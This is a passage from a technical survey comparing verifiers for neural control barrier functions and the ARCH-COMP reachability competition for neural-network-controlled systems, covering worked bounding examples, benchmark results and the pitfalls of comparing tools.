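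Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, keep more information when they multiply the gradient by the dynamics. Suppose a slope p = 1 + x and a speed q = 2x − 1, with x between 0 and 1. Separate intervals put p in [1, 2] and q in [−1, 1], so the product could be as low as −2. But p − 1 and q + 1 are never negative, so neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

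pq ≥ q − p + 1 = x − 1.

The right-hand side is never below −1, which is the true minimum. This technique, McCormick relaxation, gives a bound that is still linear in x, so the verifier can combine it with the other linear bounds. The verifier then splits the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, until each one is settled.

They verified one tanh network for each of six systems with two to four state dimensions. Most networks had two layers of 64 neurons, and the largest had three layers of 128, 256 and 128. Verification times ranged from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes. dReal could be applied to four of the networks and solved two, in 635 and 1,820 seconds. The new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on those two, which is more than 300 times faster. The comparison is fair because both methods were run on identical weights.

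### Shared names, different problems

The three barrier-function papers have no trained networks in common. Wang and colleagues use two systems that appear in neither of the other papers. Zhang and colleagues and Vertovec and colleagues both use Darboux and the aircraft, but Zhang's group trained ReLU networks and Vertovec's group trained tanh networks. Vertovec and colleagues make no direct comparison with ReLU methods, which they say would not be meaningful.

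The aircraft tasks also differ in what must be proved. Zhang and colleagues ask whether at least one permitted steering command keeps the aircraft safe. Vertovec and colleagues use the same steering formula as Zhang and colleagues' nominal controller but build it into the dynamics, so no other command is available. A certificate can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, when Zhang and colleagues gave dReal the nominal controller, it returned a state where that controller decreases b too fast, although a safe command exists there.

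The barrier inequality also varies:

| | Zhang and colleagues' exact method | Wang and colleagues' training loop | Vertovec and colleagues' linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | Tanh | Tanh |
| States checked for the inequality | Boundary only | All states that meet the constraint | All states in the certified region |
| α(b) | Not needed at the boundary | 0.5b | b |
| Graphics processor | RTX 3080 | A40 | GTX 1060 |

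The choice of α affects which certificates a verifier accepts. Suppose ẋ = 3(1 − x) and b(x) = 1 − x. The system approaches x = 1 without crossing it, so the region is safe. But b falls at a rate of 3b, which satisfies the inequality with α(b) = 3b and violates it with α(b) = b. A verifier that checks only the boundary would accept this certificate, while one that uses α(b) = b everywhere would correctly reject it under its stricter condition.

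For Darboux with two layers of 64 ReLUs, Zhang and colleagues report 32 seconds. Vertovec and colleagues' fastest time for a network with two layers of 64 neurons is 1.7 seconds, on an older graphics processor. The ratio of about 19 does not measure a speed-up, because the activation, the weights and the condition being checked all differ. Each paper supports the claim that its method scales better than an SMT solver, but none shows which of the three methods is fastest.

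The name "Cart Pole" also refers to different problems in different papers. In Cersyve-9, it limits both the cart's position and the pole's angle under a fixed linear controller. Vertovec and colleagues' version limits only the position and leaves the force as a free input, while Zhou and colleagues' version is a stability problem.

### Certificates trained to suit the verifier

The way a certificate was trained can also favor a verifier. Wang and colleagues stop training only when their own verifier accepts the network, so its bounds are tight enough on the final network. The SMT solver guided a separate training run, so it checked different weights. The comparison is a fair test of the two complete training procedures, but it is weaker evidence about the two verifiers.

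LSNC-ReLU has a milder form of the problem, because CT-BaB uses branch and bound, as α,β-CROWN does. The certificate also suits Vibecheck, which uses similar techniques, but the other verifiers may have done poorly partly because the certificate is suited to a different kind of bound from the ones they compute.

An engineer who needs a certificate should train networks to be easy to verify, but a benchmark for comparing verifiers should include certificates from several training methods, and every verifier should run on all of them. The benchmark should also include invalid certificates that look valid. Zhang and colleagues tested two invalid certificates, but they had stopped training them after three and five passes over the data, so the errors were large. All the networks in Vertovec and colleagues' results passed, so, like ViT, they could not be used to detect a verifier that accepted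 everything.

### What a shared test set would have to fix

A shared test set would first need to publish fixed weights as files, so that nobody retrains the certificate. For continuous-time problems, these files should also define the gradient, including how to treat ReLU kinks, because VNN-LIB has no notation for derivatives.

The designers would have to state the equations of the dynamics with all their constants, the limits on the control, and whether the controller is fixed or free. If a network or another approximation stands in for the equations, its error bound should be part of the problem. The verifier of Vertovec and colleagues, for example, replaces the dynamics on each small region with a linear function plus a guaranteed limit on the error. Wang and colleagues allow either guaranteed limits or estimates from samples, but a proof based on samples could miss a state where the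 dynamics are worse.

The domain must also be the same, since a larger box takes longer to search and may contain counterexamples outside the smaller one. The specification should also state what counts as leaving the box, and fix α if the inequality applies at points off the boundary.

Finally, the test set needs a minimum size for the certified region, or an empty region could pass, as in Cersyve-9. A simple way to impose one is to use Peruffo and colleagues' first condition and require the certificate to mark every state in a given starting box as safe. An empty region would fail this requirement, and a verifier can check it with ordinary bounds on the network's output. For small systems, the designers could choose the box by computing the largest safe region on a grid. For larger systems, they would have to rely on simulations, which can show that a box is too large but cannot prove that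 any certificate could cover it.

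## ARCH-COMP, where controller and physical system are verified together

Researchers who verify controllers have a common test set, which those who verify certificates lack. ARCH-COMP is a "friendly competition" of the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems, and one of its categories covers physical systems with neural-network controllers. The tools in this category need no certificate. They compute where a system can go from a given set of starting states and check whether it avoids unsafe states or reaches a goal in time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which developers applied four tools to 12 benchmarks.

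### Computing every state the system can reach

In nearly all the benchmarks, the physical system changes continuously according to ẋ = f(x, u), while the controller works in steps. It reads the state x, computes a command u, and holds that command until the next reading, perhaps a tenth of a second later. Engineers call this sample-and-hold.

Reachability analysis follows the same cycle with sets instead of single states:

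1. Start with the set of all allowed initial states.
2. Bound the controller's output over that set, as an open-loop verifier would.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the system can reach under those commands by the next reading, and every state it passes through on the way.
4. Check these states against the property, then return to step 2 with the new set.

The analysis stops at a fixed time, called the horizon. Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation, so the tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes, zonotopes or Taylor models, which are polynomials with guaranteed error bounds. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the horizon; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

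A single trajectory is enough to prove a violation. CORA and JuliaReach simulate one and then compute a guaranteed enclosure around it, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

### How errors can hide a safe system

A small example shows how the enclosures can grow. Let the state be a single number x, let the next state be x + u, and let the controller choose u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. Suppose it starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −3 and 3 for 20 steps, which it does.

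A simple tool bounds x and u separately. At the first step, x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], so the tool computes a range of [−1.5, 1.5] for their sum.

| Step | True set | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.125 to 0.125 | −3.375 to 3.375 |

By step 3, the computed set extends past the limit and the proof fails. The upper bound of 1.5 combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, but at x = 1 the controller outputs −0.5. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, observe that this approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary. They give a two-dimensional system that is stable with and without its controller, but the approach cannot find a box that it can prove the system never leaves.

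Splitting the starting set helps, but the computation required grows quickly with the horizon. In the example, a proof for 20 steps needs about 1,100 intervals. A better method tracks how u depends on x. If the tool can prove that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5x, the next state is within 0.1 of 0.5x. The computed sets then shrink to ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3, and approach ±0.2.

The shape of the enclosure causes a second kind of error. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool turns its previous box by the same angle and encloses the result in a new upright box. Each box has sides about 1.41 times as long as the last. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box's sides are 16 times as long as the square's. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) gives this accumulation,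 known as the wrapping effect, as a reason bounds become too loose over long horizons.

Something similar happened in the competition's spacecraft-docking task, which no tool has solved. CORA's simulated trajectories looked stable, but its computed reachable set grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the task's nonlinear speed limit, though CORA's result suggests that accumulated error also contributes.

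### Adaptive cruise control

In this task, a car follows another car that suddenly brakes. Each car's position x, speed v and acceleration a obey

ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term represents air drag. The lead car's command is −2 throughout. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's command every 0.1 seconds.

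The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres, with a speed of 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The following car starts between 10 and 11 metres, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. For the next 5 seconds, the distance between them must be at least 10 + 1.4v, where v is the following car's speed.

This property is not very demanding. A car that held 30.2 metres per second while the car in front braked would still be about 67 metres behind it after 5 seconds, even from the worst starting positions, and the rule requires only 52 metres. The gap would fall below the required distance less than two seconds later. The proof mainly rules out a controller that speeds up towards the car in front.

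### The single pendulum, and three versions of one problem

The second task is an inverted pendulum, a rod with a ball at the top and a motor at the pivot. With the benchmark's constants, its angle θ from the upright position obeys

θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where T is the torque that the controller sets every 0.05 seconds. The angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and the angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second, the angle must stay between 0 and 1.

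*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the previous year's results on the same tasks and the same type of server. These are the times in seconds for both years. Every result is a proof except immrax's on the pendulum.

| Tool | Cruise control, 2025 | Cruise control, 2026 | Pendulum, 2025 | Pendulum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.091 | 3.176 | 3.810 | 4.083 |
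| CROWN-Reach | 2.525 | 2.920 | 0.633 | 0.647 |
| immrax | 0.066 | 0.120 | 0.005 (violated) | 0.028 (violated) |
| JuliaReach | 0.638 | 0.492 | 11.126 | 4.137 |
| NNV | 26.751 | Did not enter | 99.484 | Did not enter |

The tools can disagree on the pendulum without any of them being wrong, because immrax cannot yet handle sample-and-hold and instead analyses a controller that updates its command continuously. Under that assumption, a pendulum that starts with the largest angle and velocity is still beyond 1 radian after half a second. One likely reason for the difference is that a held command was computed when the pendulum was leaning further over, so it pushes harder than a fresh command would.

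A third version of the problem also fails. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reran the 2025 tasks in discrete time, with the approximation that the competition prescribes for such tools:

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt.

Here each new angle depends on the old velocity, so the torque affects the angle one step late. If the pendulum accelerated from rest at a constant rate a, it would turn by 0.125a in half a second, but ten steps of this approximation give only 0.1125a. This 10 per cent shortfall can break a property that holds by a small margin. Two goals in another task, a cart with a rotating weight, also fail in discrete time, although all four of the 2026 tools proved them in continuous time. A result from this competition therefore means little without the exact timing model.

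### The 2026 results as a whole

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances, counted from the list for CORA, the only tool with an entry for every one.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unknown | No result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradict one another. This is useful evidence that the results are correct, because the tools use largely separate code to bound the networks' outputs and the physical system's motion.

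The hardest task that any tool solved in full was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach could not verify it. All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, so the difficulty comes mostly from applying them repeatedly. In the cart-pole task, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. No tool verified this task for the full starting set.

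Training matters here as much as it did for certificates. The navigation task has two controllers for the same robot, one with standard training and one trained on sets of states to make it more robust. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one.

All four tools gave the same answers as in 2025, and the main change was in speed. JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum instance fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its Taylor-model libraries were rewritten. Smaller differences probably mean little. For example, CORA's time on an airplane task rose from 2.7 to 6.8 seconds on the same hardware.

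### A fixed horizon compared with a certificate

These proofs cover one set of starting states for a limited time, from 0.4 seconds in a double-pendulum instance to 40 seconds for docking. A valid certificate covers all future time from its safe region, as long as the system stays within the states that the verifier checked. This difference matters in the cruise-control task, where the car that holds its speed passes a 5-second test but fails soon afterwards.

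Reachability analysis has advantages too. It does not require training a certificate, and it can show that a system reaches a goal by a deadline, which a safety certificate cannot. It also works when the starting set is not forward invariant.

Sometimes it can give a guarantee with no time limit. In the one-dimensional example, the better method showed that every state between −1 and 1 moves to a state between −0.6 and 0.6. The second interval lies inside the first, so [−1, 1] is forward invariant. A tool that finds such a set has in effect found a certificate. None of the 12 benchmarks requires this, but it would be a natural addition.

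### No ranking, but common hardware

ARCH-COMP publishes a separate table of results for each tool and no overall score. Sasaki and colleagues write that the aim is to show what existing tools can do, and that the choice of benchmarks involved compromises that may favour some tools. Omitting an overall score is sensible when the tools do not analyse the same systems, and it avoids the distortions of VNN-COMP's scoring. But wrong answers are not penalised, and readers have to compare the tables themselves.

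The competition puts more effort into making the results repeatable. *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes the process. Developers upload their tool with instructions for building a Docker container. A server runs the tool and returns the results with a log, and the developers can fix problems and resubmit before publication. The code and results then go into a public archive. All four tools in the neural-network category passed this evaluation. Four of ARCH-COMP's seven categories had no tools in the evaluation.

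Every tool runs on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. This makes running times easier to compare than in VNN-COMP, where teams choose among three machines. But the server does not suit every tool equally, since CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use a graphics processor and the published specification lists none.

Repeatable results can still be unclear. On the attitude-control task, which concerns a rotating rigid body, immrax's table for 2026 lists a violation, but the accompanying text reports a successful verification. The other three tools proved the property. The task description, however, says the aim is to show that the property does *not* hold.

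### Settings, starting sets and simplified questions

As in VNN-COMP, developers know the tasks in advance and tune their tools to them. CORA's developers adjusted the tool's parameters for every benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5 across tasks, and its developers also choose by hand how to split the starting set. According to Holzinger and Ladner, the organizers have tried secret benchmarks to prevent such tuning, but only in the category for simpler, piecewise linear systems.

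Tools can perform differently when people other than their developers run them. In Akinwande and colleagues' rerun, CROWN-Reach could not settle the cruise-control task and CORA could not settle the quadrotor task, although both tools had proved these tasks in the competition. The difference may come from the rerun's use of discrete time rather than from the tools' settings. Akinwande and colleagues' own tool, CLIPPER, proved six of the eight instances whose properties hold in discrete time, but it had an advantage because its developers ran it.

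The tables also record partial results differently. CORA's table marks cart-pole as proved, with an asterisk, because the tool succeeded on a starting set with each range cut to 40 per cent, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. JuliaReach proved docking on a quarter of the original volume, but its table lists the task as unknown.

VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance task related to ACAS Xu, shows that verifying a simplified property can be misleading. The system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the property must hold however the pilot follows the advice. The tools instead assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together (the worst case). For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the middle case, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found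 a violation in the worst case, so the original property is false for that speed.

A standard file format would prevent some of these differences. The competition distributes its networks as ONNX files, but it describes the properties in plain text and the physical systems as program code. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a counterpart to VNN-LIB that would state the starting set and the property precisely. They also suggest perhaps using a single file that also specifies the control period and how the controller connects to the system.
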